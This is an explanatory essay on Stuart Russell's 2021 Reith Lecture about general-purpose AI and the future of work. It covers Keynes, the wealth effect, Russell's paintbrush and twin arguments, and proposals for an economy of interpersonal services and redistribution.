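# Stuart Russell's Reith Lecture "AI in the Economy": general-purpose AI and the future of work

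## The lecture, its occasion and its question

"AI in the Economy" is a radio lecture by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell about how advanced artificial intelligence would affect paid work. It is the third of four lectures he gave for the BBC in 2021 under the title "Living with Artificial Intelligence". Russell argued that machines will eventually do most of what people now do for a living, and that people might then earn money mainly by attending to one another in person, as therapists, tutors, coaches and carers.

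The four talks are part of the Reith Lectures, which the BBC began in 1948 in honour of its first director-general, Lord Reith. In most years since then, the BBC has invited a leading figure to address a general audience on a question of the day. Russell was the first computer scientist invited, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell himself founded the Center at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to work on machines that stay under human control. By then he had taught at Berkeley for three decades and had written, with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities use. He trained in physics at Oxford and in computer science at Stanford. He is not an economist, and the third lecture took him furthest from his own field.

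The series is mainly about controlling AI. In *The Biggest Event in Human History*, given at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Russell explained what AI is and why success in building it might also be the last event in human history. In *AI in warfare* (2021), given in Manchester, he argued for international limits on weapons that choose and kill their targets without human supervision. In the closing lecture, *AI: A Future for Humans*, given in Newcastle, he proposed machines designed to be uncertain about what people want, so that they defer to people and allow themselves to be switched off.

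The third lecture fits a little awkwardly among the others. The danger in the last lecture arises when a machine does something its owner never wanted, whereas a machine can put someone out of work by doing exactly what its owner bought it to do. Aligning machines' values with ours would therefore not solve the problem of unemployment. In an interview from Davos, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge summarised in *Stuart Russell on AI in the news*, Russell likewise separated stories about jobs from stories about whether capable machines will have values aligned with ours.

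Russell gave the lecture at the University of Edinburgh in autumn 2021. The journalist Anita Anand chaired it, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Radio 4 broadcast it on 15 December as a 58-minute programme, and the World Service carried a shorter version the same day. The programme note for BBC Radio 4's *AI in the economy* gives its question as "How will the economy adapt as work is increasingly done by machines?" According to the note, economists' forecasts range from happy teamwork between people and AI to a world in which most people have no place in the economy. The note also includes the question of whether the economist John Maynard Keynes was correct that we were born to "strive".

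The account below relies on published summaries of the lecture and on similar statements Russell made elsewhere. The most useful summary is the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, which condenses the whole series and quotes Russell briefly. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* is, in its writer's words, "quick and sketchy", but it keeps some of the economic vocabulary that the BBC left out. The fullest source for Russell's similar statements is a January 2022 interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast, published by its presenter, Robin Pomeroy, as *The promises and perils of AI*, in which Russell covered much of the same ground a few weeks after the broadcast. The interview is good evidence of what he thought that winter, but only indirect evidence of what the Edinburgh audience heard.

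### Two terms

Russell told Pomeroy that general-purpose AI means a system that can do, or very quickly learn to do, any task people can do with their intellects, and do it as well as people or better. In the first lecture, according to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose writer attended, he similarly described a machine that soon learns to perform well "across the full range of tasks that humans can perform". Other people call this human-level AI or artificial general intelligence. Russell told Pomeroy that he settled on "general-purpose" partly because it sounds less threatening than "superintelligent".

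The definition is demanding, and in January 2022 Russell thought the field was not very close to meeting it. He put the median expert estimate at around 2045 and called himself "a little more on the conservative side". He also said that general-purpose AI would not arrive on a single day, because each advance widens the range of tasks that machines can do. This point matters more for work than the date does, because if Russell is right, the effects on employment begin long before any machine meets the full definition.

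Prospect's writer had two doubts about the idea of general-purpose AI. The first was whether anybody would want a single machine that can design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred and teach a child to read. This does little to weaken Russell's economic argument, because an employer who wants to replace staff could use a separate system for each job. The second was that it may be impossible to match everything people can do without also reproducing their capacity for feeling and empathy, since we know of no mind whose abilities can be added or left out at will. If so, work that calls for empathy may be the last that machines learn to do, or they may never learn it. Either outcome would suit Russell's proposal about personal services, but if machines never learn such work, AI that is general-purpose in his full sense will never arrive.

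The second term, technological unemployment, comes from Keynes, who used it in 1930 for the unemployment that results when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012) that Keynes was distinguishing this from unemployment caused by temporary economic breakdowns. In a slump, people lose work because spending has collapsed, and they can hope to get it back when spending recovers. Technological unemployment could persist even in a thriving economy, because the same output takes fewer people.

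The definition compares how fast machines replace labour with how fast people find new uses for it, rather than counting the jobs destroyed. If a million clerks lose their posts to software and soon find other work, there has been much automation but hardly any technological unemployment. So even a long list of occupations that AI can perform cannot by itself establish Russell's case. He has to show that the search for new uses of human labour will fall behind and stay behind. Keynes did not believe that it would stay behind, at least not in any sense he thought regrettable, and called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

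### From Aristotle to Keynes

In the interview with Pomeroy, Russell traced the worry to Aristotle, who imagined looms that weave by themselves and plectrums that pluck the lyre without a human hand. Russell paraphrased him as saying that with such devices "we wouldn't need any workers". He found it remarkable that Aristotle wrote this in about 350 BC.

Russell takes from Aristotle the premise that machines able to do all the work would leave no need for workers. Aristotle was not worried about unemployment, since the workers he had in mind were largely slaves. Eurozine's *Will the population become redundant?* explains that he regarded slaves as tools by nature and speculated that mechanical tools might one day replace them. Greek thinkers despised working for a living and believed the good life lay in politics, so a self-operating loom was no threat to a free citizen. The fear of unemployment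 came later, in societies where most people live by selling their labour.

Russell's next example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. He mentions them only briefly, as people who worried that machines would leave them unemployed. Skidelsky, in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves* (2019), dates the fear of labour-saving technology to the start of the Industrial Revolution, and says it has returned because the new machines seem ready to replace human brains as well as muscles. "Luddite" has since become a term of abuse. According to the World Socialist Movement, Russell recalled in the third lecture that economists had dismissed technological unemployment as a Luddite fantasy, and said that he disagreed.

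Keynes is the most important figure in the lecture. His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) began in 1928 as a talk to small societies at Winchester College and Cambridge. He expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930 and published it that October, during the slump. He opens by complaining of "a bad attack of economic pessimism". Keynes thought his contemporaries had mistaken growing pains for old age, and he invited them to look a hundred years ahead.

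Keynes forecast that by about 2030 the standard of life in what he called progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. That requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He relied heavily on compound interest, and reckoned that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a hundred years (the exact figure is nearer seven and a quarter). He also thought it possible that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing would need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He concluded that, without major wars or a large rise in population, "the economic problem", by which he meant the struggle for subsistence, might be solved within the century, or at least be within sight of solution.

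Keynes explained how growth could end that struggle, even if people always want more, by dividing human needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but thought that absolute needs could be met, perhaps sooner than people expected, after which we would prefer to spend our energies on other things. Much of his argument depends on this step, but he did little to defend it. If relative needs are strong enough, people may go on working long hours to outdo one another however rich they become.

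The best-known number in the essay is the fifteen-hour week. Keynes expected that most people would still want some work to be contented, and he suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" as a way of sharing out what little remained. He did not claim that the labour market would settle at fifteen hours on its own, and no such week has arrived. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, called the prediction that technology would remove the need for work "far off the mark".

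Keynes thought that, beyond the shorter week, mankind would face its "real", "permanent" problem of how to use freedom from pressing economic cares and how "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared a general "nervous breakdown", and observed that most of the idle rich, who already had this freedom, had failed disastrously at using it. He wrote that we have been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". Radio 4's note paraphrases this as our being *born* to strive, which is a stronger claim, since people can unlearn their training. The paraphrase has some basis, though, because Keynes wrote elsewhere in the essay that nature had evolved us, including our impulses and deepest instincts, to solve the economic problem.

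Russell puts Keynes's permanent problem to a different use. He told Pomeroy that those who best cultivate the art of life will be the most successful in an automated future, and that one could argue Keynes held this view. Keynes did praise the peoples who keep "the art of life itself" alive, but in the same sentence he praised them because they "do not sell themselves for the means of life". For Keynes, the art of life was a way to fill leisure once earning had stopped mattering, whereas Russell hopes people can earn a living by practising it for one another. Keynes came closer to Russell's idea when he wrote that people in the age of abundance will honour anyone who can show them how to spend each day well, though Russell needs such people to be paid as well as honoured.

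### How a computer scientist came to the question

Russell dates the shift in economists' opinion to the years around his first visit to the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos, in 2015. He told Pomeroy that he attended a dinner on the "new digital economy" at which several Nobel prize winners and other distinguished economists were due to speak. One after another, they said they would rather talk about AI and technological unemployment, which they considered the biggest problem in the world, at least economically. Russell was less impressed by their remedies, and he was still sarcastic seven years later about one person's proposal for private unemployment insurance.

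The story very probably figured in the lecture too, since the BBC's summary mentions a succession of Nobel-winning economists and attributes almost the same phrase to them. It is weak evidence about the economics profession, because Russell names nobody and a few eminent guests' remarks over dinner are not a survey. The companion programme that Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry made for Radio 4, also called *AI in the Economy*, described economists as divided. But the dinner does explain why Russell felt entitled to press the question. He had heard people with far better credentials in the subject call it urgent, and he thought they had little idea what to do about it.

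Russell returned to the subject several times before the Edinburgh lecture. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* is mainly about keeping machines under control, but it also discusses the future of work. In the same period he suggested that the Forum bring economists together with science fiction writers, which led to a series of workshops from April 2020. In *The history and future of AI* (2021), published in an economics journal that autumn, he wrote that the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI were hard to predict but would have "an enormous impact on the global economy" and on people's roles in it.

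The first of two claims in the lecture that need testing is that most paid work will disappear. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell said that AI at this level would push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment", a much larger claim than that some trades will suffer while others grow. Prospect's writer thought it "historically illiterate" to imagine that AI would simply bring either mass unemployment or total leisure, because earlier technologies had changed whole societies rather than just slotting into existing jobs. Russell's reply depends on a thought experiment in which every worker has an unpaid twin, and on whether the past is any guide to machines of this kind.

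The second claim is that interpersonal services, meaning work whose value lies in one person attending to another, could replace the jobs that are lost. When people can no longer sell routine physical or mental labour, Russell said, as quoted by the BBC, "we can still supply our humanity". The two claims may conflict. Comforting the bereaved and teaching a child require intellect, so general-purpose AI would by definition do them at least as well as people do. People would then still be paid for such work only if customers wanted a human being to do it, even when a machine would do it better.

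## Why Russell expects most paid work to disappear

### The wealth effect

Economists have long argued that machines need not cause lasting unemployment, and Russell takes the argument seriously. When a machine does a job more cheaply than a person did, customers save money if prices fall, and owners keep the savings if they don't. They spend that money on other things, and other people find work supplying them. In the interview with Pomeroy, which the World Economic Forum published in full, Russell described this as a "recycling of labour" from areas that are becoming automated to areas that are not. According to the World Socialist Movement, he called it the wealth effect in the lecture.

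This reply has held up well in the past. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers worked on the land in the eighteenth century, and fewer than 2 per cent do today. Their descendants found other work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, applies the same reasoning to AI in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It argues that if robots let fewer electricians install the same amount of cable, the rest can do other work, and output per head eventually rises.

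All of this depends on there being other work that machines cannot do as cheaply. Farmhands could move to factories, and later to offices, because tractors could not sew shirts or keep accounts. Russell disputes that such work will remain. He does expect automation to create enormous wealth. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, estimated that general-purpose AI could raise world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, enough to give everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. The last tenfold rise in output per head took from 1820 to 2010 and needed a great many workers, but he wrote that with general-purpose AI there would be "no need to employ armies of specialists".

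### Wider brushes and fewer painters

In Edinburgh, Russell illustrated his disagreement with the economists with a paintbrush analogy, which the World Socialist Movement calls "ingenious". In *Human Compatible*, the width of the brush stands for the painter's productivity. With a very fine brush, painting a house takes so long that hardly anyone can afford it, so there are few painters. As brushes get wider, the price falls, more people have their houses painted, and the number of painters grows. Once nearly everyone who wants a painted house has one, better tools let fewer painters do all the work.

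Some made-up numbers, not Russell's, show how the same kind of progress can first create jobs and then destroy them. The number of painters in a town equals the number of houses painted in a year divided by the number one painter can paint in that time.

| Tool | Houses per worker per year | Houses painted per year | Painters employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine brush | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary brush | 2 | 800 | 400 |
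| Supervised robots | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |

When ordinary brushes replace fine ones, each painter becomes 20 times as productive. But the number of houses painted grows 160-fold, so there is work for eight times as many painters. When robots arrive, productivity rises 25-fold but the number of houses painted rises by only a quarter, so 95 per cent of the jobs disappear. Employment rises only when demand grows by a larger factor than productivity.

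Economists express this through the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that price is inversely proportional to productivity, so that doubling productivity halves the price. If productivity then rises by a factor *k* and the elasticity is *e*, employment is multiplied by *k* to the power (*e* − 1). Employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the invented town, the elasticity falls from about 1.7 to about 0.07.

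Real industries have followed this path. Bessen (2018) studied American textiles, steel and cars from the nineteenth century onwards and found that employment in such industries rose and then fell. Over more than a hundred years, the elasticity of demand dropped from a range of 2.13 to 6.77 to a range of 0.02 to 0.16. Russell made a similar point in a January 2026 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). He said that higher productivity does not raise demand in a saturated market, as happened with cars and mass production in the 1920s, and that in the end "you simply need fewer people".

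The analogy describes a real effect, but only in one trade, and the wealth effect doesn't imply that every trade will keep its workers. If painters in the invented town earn £30,000 a year and wages are the only cost, the town pays £12 million to have 800 houses painted with ordinary brushes. With robots, it pays £600,000 for 1,000 houses, which leaves householders with £11.4 million to spend on something else. At £30,000 each, that would pay for 380 workers in other trades, the same as the number of painters who lost their jobs.

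For Russell to be right despite the wealth effect, the householders' £11.4 million must create no jobs. That could happen if people had all they wanted from every trade at once, but this seems unlikely, since even Keynes allowed that our desire to outdo the neighbours may be insatiable. The other possibility is that machines do the work in the other trades as well.

### An unpaid twin for everyone

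In a thought experiment, Russell asked Pomeroy to imagine that each of us had an unpaid artificial twin who was "more cheerful and less hungover" than we are. He thought that nobody would then keep their job.

Russell used the twins as a counterexample to economists who, he said, long thought they had a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible. He did not say which proof he meant, but a single coherent counterexample, however fanciful, is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. The example cannot show that our own economy will resemble the twins' economy. That depends on how closely real machines match the twins, and Russell built three generous assumptions into them.

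He first assumes that the twins are perfect substitutes, meaning that a twin can do everything as well as its original and nobody minds which of the two turns up. If some parents insist on a human teacher, a few teachers keep their jobs. The twins also have hands, but Russell defines general-purpose AI by the tasks people do with their intellects, so a system could meet much of that definition and still be unable to unblock a drain. In *If We Succeed*, Russell adds robots for physical work, including dexterous legged ones for construction and surgery, but these are a further invention and may come later.

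The twins also cost nothing, whereas real machines need chips, electricity and maintenance. Russell expects land, and perhaps raw materials, to become relatively more expensive in a world with general-purpose AI. A person can still compete with a machine whose running costs are higher than the person's wage. But as machines get cheaper, the wage at which a person can undercut them falls too, and it may fall below what anyone can live on. The jobs that remained would then not be the kind the economists meant in their reply.

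Finally, demand for human workers falls to zero only if the supply of twins is unlimited. Russell's thought experiment falls short of his conclusion because it gives each person one twin, which only doubles the workforce. If people wanted more than twice as much as the economy now produces, employers would run out of twins and start hiring humans again. Software comes closer to an unlimited supply than literal twins would, since a company can copy it at will, although every copy needs a computer to run on. Economists who appeal to comparative advantage emphasize this limit, because a machine with limited time has to leave some tasks to others.

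If all three assumptions hold, the wealth effect no longer protects workers. The householders still have £11.4 million to spend and still want meals, holidays and piano lessons. But a laid-off painter who applies to a restaurant finds a twin already working in the kitchen, and the same thing happens at the hotel and the music school. Russell told Pomeroy that labour can move only to areas that are "still not automated", and once machines can do everything, there are no such areas. He makes exceptions for work that humans are intrinsically better at and work that we choose not to automate.

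### Warehouses, taxis and a billion jobs

The twins are hypothetical, and when Russell discussed actual jobs in 2022, he made a more modest argument about how quickly they could disappear. In a modern e-commerce warehouse, he explained, robots already carry the shelving units to a worker, who stands in one place and picks out the right object. Machines could not yet do the picking. He thought three or four million people in the world had this job. Amazon had been running a competition to find a robot that could do it, and a successful one would eliminate those jobs "at a stroke", because the warehouse would need no redesign.

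Russell's larger example was taxis. He put the number of formal and informal taxi drivers worldwide at about 25 million and guessed that a ride in a self-driving taxi would cost perhaps a quarter as much as one in an ordinary taxi. At that price people would surely take many more rides. But unlike a wider paintbrush, which still needs a painter, a self-driving taxi needs no driver, so the extra demand would create work only for the people who clean, repair and supervise the cars.

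He then generalised from single occupations to abilities. He said that machine vision alone, which also makes it possible to automate farm work and warehouse picking, "easily has the potential to impact 500 million jobs", and that language understanding could affect another 500 million. Russell did not explain how he reached these very round numbers. "Impact" could also mean anything from giving a radiographer software that flags suspicious scans to replacing a fruit picker with a robot. The figures are best read as a rough indication of how much work depends on seeing and on language.

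Russell questioned whether people can find new kinds of work, and train for them, as fast as machines gain the ability to do the old ones. He made fun of the idea that everyone could retrain as a data scientist, since the world does not need 2.5 billion data scientists and may not even need 2.5 million. It does need more people to look after the elderly, but someone who has driven a truck for 25 years cannot easily switch to that. This argument is much easier to accept than the one about twins because it requires only that automation move faster than retraining, which could happen long before machines can do everything. It also establishes less, because even if retraining is slow, everyone could still find work eventually.

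### The timetable, then and now

In early 2022 Russell expected general-purpose AI to arrive somewhat later than the experts' median date of about 2045. He told Pomeroy that he liked the estimate of John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who had said it would take between five and 500 years. In *If We Succeed*, Russell called the current language systems "brittle and often parrot-like" and doubted that more data and computing power would be enough. He wanted conceptual breakthroughs in understanding language, in making decisions over long periods, and in using what a system already knows to learn more.

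Part of that assessment is already out of date. By late 2026, people routinely talk to language models, and AI agents carry out long programming tasks on their own. Russell told Handelsblatt in January that driverless cars now fill whole streets in San Francisco. But in the same interview he guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that the remaining breakthroughs would arrive before the AI investment bubble burst, and a 75 per cent chance that the bubble would burst first. He called this a gut feeling, and AI has improved a good deal since then.

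Other people have also become more alarmed about AI's effect on jobs. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter with computer scientists and some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports their warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could put many people out of work. That description is looser than Russell's definition of general-purpose AI, but ten years is well within the careers of people now working. In November Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, went as far as Russell, forecasting that superhuman AI could eventually end human employment. IBTimes UK's *Human Employment Will Go Away* (2026) reports that Lin saw robotics as a remaining challenge. The example of the twins hides this same gap between mental and physical work. But these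 forecasts go well beyond current employment figures. In July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026).

Russell has spoken more starkly about jobs since the lecture. On a podcast in December 2025 he said that AI systems were taking on "pretty much everything we currently call work", and described a scenario in which countries suddenly face 80 per cent unemployment. He offered the figure to illustrate what being unprepared would look like, not as an estimate. *Massive Job Cut Claim* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported his remarks under a headline that AI "could cut 80% jobs".

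In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell explained what would drive employers to automate and what holds them back. Many modern jobs, he said, are "language in, language out", including his own and his interviewer's. These jobs are protected for now because AI makes mistakes. Employers have to judge how many mistakes each part of the business can tolerate, and some have judged wrongly. Russell's example was the payments company Klarna, which replaced customer service staff with AI and rehired people six months later. As error rates fall towards zero, that protection weakens. Competition adds to the pressure to automate, since a firm that halves its costs forces its rivals to follow. He thought shareholders would even demand that an AI replace the chief executive because a competitor had already replaced its own. He added that governments could reserve some professions for humans by law, and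 he had no doubt that politicians would protect their own profession first.

### Ball's objection

Philip Ball, the science writer who reviewed the lectures for Prospect, called it historically illiterate to imagine a "simplistic human-to-robot switch" in a society that otherwise keeps the same goals, demands and infrastructure. He pointed out that the factory, the car and the computer also changed where people live, how they deal with one another and what rights they have. Ball called the idea "our common mistake" and did not attribute it to Russell.

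Some of it still applies to Russell. His warehouse example is a literal human-to-robot switch, since he told Pomeroy that "you'd really just be putting a robot in the place where the human was". His count of taxi drivers works the same way. Someone who counted coachmen and grooms in 1900 could have produced an equally frightening number, and would have missed the garages, motels and suburbs that came later. A list of threatened jobs leaves out jobs that don't exist yet, which is a good reason not to add up Russell's figures and call the total a forecast of unemployment.

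Ball's objection is weaker against the argument about the twins. The car created work for people because it could do only one thing, and people had to build the roads, repair the engines and run the motels. General-purpose AI, on Russell's definition, could also learn the new tasks, even those nobody has thought of yet. However much AI changes society, new occupations will be open to machines as soon as they are open to people. Russell also thought that the rest of society would have to change, which is why he brought economists and science fiction writers together.

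This answer depends on machines being truly general and on their reaching the new work before people have settled into it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives a reason to expect a long delay, arguing that industries take decades to reorganise themselves around a technology and that even software engineering, which took up coding agents early, has barely begun. The essay also speculates that software will stop being a single product for billions of users and will instead be tailored to each team, perhaps written in-house. Somebody would then have to sit with each team and find out what it needs. At first a person would probably do this, and Ball's history would hold, but a general-purpose system in Russell's sense could learn to do it too.

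## An economy of interpersonal services

Russell argued that machines will take over paid work, except for tasks at which people are intrinsically better and tasks that we would rather not hand over. He thinks helping another person to live well may be both kinds of task. According to BBC Radio 4's programme note for the lecture, he suggested, "perhaps counter-intuitively", that investing more in the humanities and the arts would raise the status and pay of professions based on interpersonal services.

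### Knowing what it is like

In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell illustrated the human advantage with the example of hitting your thumb with a hammer. Anyone who has done it can empathise with someone else who does, without a doctorate in neuroscience, and anyone who hasn't can easily find out what it feels like. Most people also know, or will come to know, what it is like to be jilted or to lose a parent. Russell said we can help one another with such things because we have the same nervous systems.

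Russell takes the argument further in *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a McKinsey Global Institute conversation with James Manyika, then the institute's chairman. Manyika objects that machines could mimic empathy. Russell replies that "they don't know what it's like", and that this affects how they respond. A poet can read a draft and sense how it would feel to a reader. A machine could study five million jokes and five million non-jokes and learn to tell them apart, but it would not find the jokes funny. Manyika then suggests that automated systems might show empathy better than people do. Russell answers that part of what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

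That last answer is separate from the hammer example, which is meant to explain why people do the job better. If the explanation is correct, patients should recover faster with human therapists and children should learn more from human tutors, which researchers can check. The explanation is also open to doubt, because many midwives have never given birth and few oncologists have had cancer. They learn what their patients go through largely by listening and reading, and a language model has far more first-hand accounts to draw on than any of them.

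The argument about caring doesn't depend on people being better than machines at any task. If a customer wants someone who really cares, a machine that doesn't care can't provide that, however soothing its words are. This could remain true even after general-purpose AI arrives. But the argument assumes that the human provider cares, which may not be true when they are tired from a double shift.

### The babysitter and the surgeon

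Much of this work already exists, and most of it pays badly. Russell told Pomeroy that we pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000. With Manyika, he used $6 and $6,000. The figures are illustrative, but the gap is puzzling because parents presumably value their child more than their leg.

Russell's explanation is that the surgeon knows how to do the job. Surgeons draw on hundreds of years of medical research and about ten years of training, whereas childcare involves almost no training and very little science. Babysitters range from good to terrible, and one of Russell's tried to teach him and his sister to smoke when they were seven and nine.

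He therefore wants a science of how one person can improve another's life, including, for example, how to educate a particular child with a particular personality. Russell told Manyika that the world has put trillions of dollars into the science and engineering of the mobile phone and nothing comparable into this research. Schools would have to change as well. He described the present system as training people for economic functions, and mentioned the view that its designers had the late Victorian civil service in mind. He expects the work of carers and tutors to become much more valuable once they know how to do far more for people.

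Russell's explanation of the pay gap is incomplete. People earn high wages for knowledge that is scarce as well as useful, and a decade of training keeps most people from becoming surgeons. Russell wants interpersonal work to employ a large part of the population. If half the workforce trained for it, each carer would be far more skilled than today's babysitter but would also have many competitors. His example of the executive coach suggests that pay also depends on what clients can afford. He said coaches do relatively well because they serve "very rich people and corporations", and he did not credit them with a deep science. A parent who earns £20 an hour cannot pay a sitter £100 an hour to cover the working day, however much the sitter knows about child development, unless somebody else contributes.

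A successful science of care would also help machines compete with human carers. Good carers are protected today partly because nobody has written down exactly what they do. Once researchers had done so, machines could learn it too, probably faster than people could. Russell's science might make human carers much better at their jobs but still no more skilled than machines, in which case their livelihoods would depend on the argument about caring.

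Russell admits that the transition would be hard. He sees plenty of unmet needs, but says people can meet them only if they have the training, the aptitude "and even inclination". A truck driver who completes a course in elder care may still not want to do the work.

The new science would also take a long time to develop, and people cannot train in it until somebody has worked out what to teach. Universities can be slow to accept new fields. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a later interview with Russell, reports that Oxford took 125 years to approve geography as a proper subject after someone first proposed it. Even a tenth of that would be slow if employers can replace a call centre's staff in a few months. Russell concluded that the work should start "sooner rather than later".

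### Paid work or a life of leisure

Russell had tested these ideas before the lecture in the workshops for economists and science fiction writers that began in April 2020 and met online because of the pandemic. The workshops were part of Positive AI Economic Futures, a project he launched with Charles-Edouard Bouée, a fellow member of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. Russell told Pomeroy that science fiction contains worlds that seem desirable but whose economies would fail, because people would have no incentive to keep doing what the plot requires. Economists can spot such flaws, but in his view they "don't really invent things" beyond a change in a tax or an interest rate.

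More than 150 people took part in the workshops, according to Russell and Susskind's *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021). They included the novelists Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons. The organisers then interviewed 14 leading economists, according to an account of the project by the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Russell and Susskind led the resulting report, the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), which appeared on 22 November, about three weeks before the BBC broadcast the lecture. The organisers asked for futures that people might want, so the results are weak evidence of which future is likely.

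The participants disagreed about whether people should still work for a living. One camp looked forward to the end of traditional work, when people would explore, improve themselves, volunteer or do whatever else they found satisfying. Most of this camp favoured some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They conceded that schools hardly prepare anyone to shape a life without economic constraints.

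The other camp thought that traditional work might still be essential and called basic income "an admission of failure". It objected that the policy assumes most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. In that future, machines would feed, house and entertain people and otherwise leave them alone. The camp wanted people to earn their living through therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building. The remark about supplying our humanity that the BBC later quoted from the lecture appears in Russell and Susskind's account of this camp's position, so Russell was evidently presenting its case in Edinburgh. According to Podcasts Distilled, he still saw basic income as an admission of failure in late 2025.

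The objection is strongest if basic income is all that most people will ever have. A smaller payment that people could supplement with earnings would leave room for the second camp's economy, and might even help it by supporting carers while they train. People who produce "nothing of economic value" may also still do useful unpaid work, such as running a youth club.

Keynes's ideal is closer to the first camp's. Russell described it to Pomeroy as a "non-economic system", perhaps with many voluntary exchanges. In Keynes's world, a retired teacher might help a neighbour's child with fractions for pleasure, whereas in Russell's the neighbour would pay. Both worlds need an education system that teaches people how to live well, so Russell thinks much of the preparation is the same whichever we choose.

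The project ended with six visions. Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, summarised the main difficulty and a possible policy response for each.

| Vision | What would change | Main difficulty | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy grows tenfold and everyone shares the gains | A few billionaires may own nearly everything | Redistribution, perhaps through global taxes |
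| Realigned companies | Large firms build AI for the public good, without excessive power | Digital markets favour a few superstar firms | New ownership structures and antitrust rules |
| Flexible labour markets | People move into newly created occupations | Those who lose jobs are often least able to take the new ones | Retraining in later life, with a better safety net |
| Human-centric AI | Society limits automation and builds tools that raise demand for workers | Tax systems favour automation | Taxes that reward tools which complement workers |
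| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do dull and dangerous tasks, and people have more human contact | AI may bring surveillance and harsher targets | Stronger unions, workers on boards |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Unpaid activities replace most work | Life without work may feel meaningless | Basic income, perhaps with conditions |

Russell and Susskind did not claim that any of these was clearly achievable or desirable, and some need more work. In the last vision, as Catenacci describes it, everything is free and nobody needs money, so it is unclear what anyone would do with a basic income. A basic income that depended on further education would no longer be unconditional. Russell's service economy is closest to the fifth vision, but it also needs the first, because carers can earn a good living only if the people who need care have money to pay them.

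### Redistribution or ownership

If machines produce most goods, most of the income goes first to whoever owns the machines. A therapist and a tutor can pay each other for their services, but they also need money from someone else to buy the food that machines produce. Some of that money would come from rich clients, but if all of it did, most people would be competing to serve a small class of owners.

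According to the World Socialist Movement, Russell acknowledged in the lecture that wealth percolates up instead of trickling down, and said, "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution". Redistribution is compatible with his dislike of basic income as an end goal, because a government could tax the owners of machines and spend the money on wages for carers and tutors, which would keep people in work.

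Gavin Oldham, writing for Share Radio a few days after the broadcast, thought Russell had overlooked a better answer. The lecture left him with a picture of wealth in very few hands and most people living on basic income, which he called "bleak". He wanted to spread the ownership of capital through a scheme he called "Shares for Data", in which the customers of AI companies, eventually everyone, would receive shares in them. Dividends would replace wages, basic income would be only a safety net, and the new shareholders would have a say in how the technology giants behave.

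The scheme would give people property and votes, which are harder for the next government to take away than a benefit. But at a dividend yield of 4 per cent, replacing a wage of £30,000 would take £750,000 in shares per person. Shares in AI companies might become valuable enough if machines did most of the world's work, but they are unlikely to be worth so much in the years when the first truck drivers lose their jobs. Oldham's plan also doesn't address the second camp's complaint, because someone living on dividends may be richer than someone living on basic income but has no more of an economic role.

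### Machines as therapists and tutors

Recent trials give little support to the idea that only people can do interpersonal work well. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists.

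The trial's comparison group received no treatment, however, so we don't know whether a therapist would have done better. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for that caution. In its tests, some chatbots replied with a list of bridges to a message from someone who had just lost a job and was asking about tall bridges in New York. Developers can train a model to avoid that mistake. But the paper also argues that a therapeutic relationship requires human characteristics such as identity and having something at stake, and better training may not supply those.

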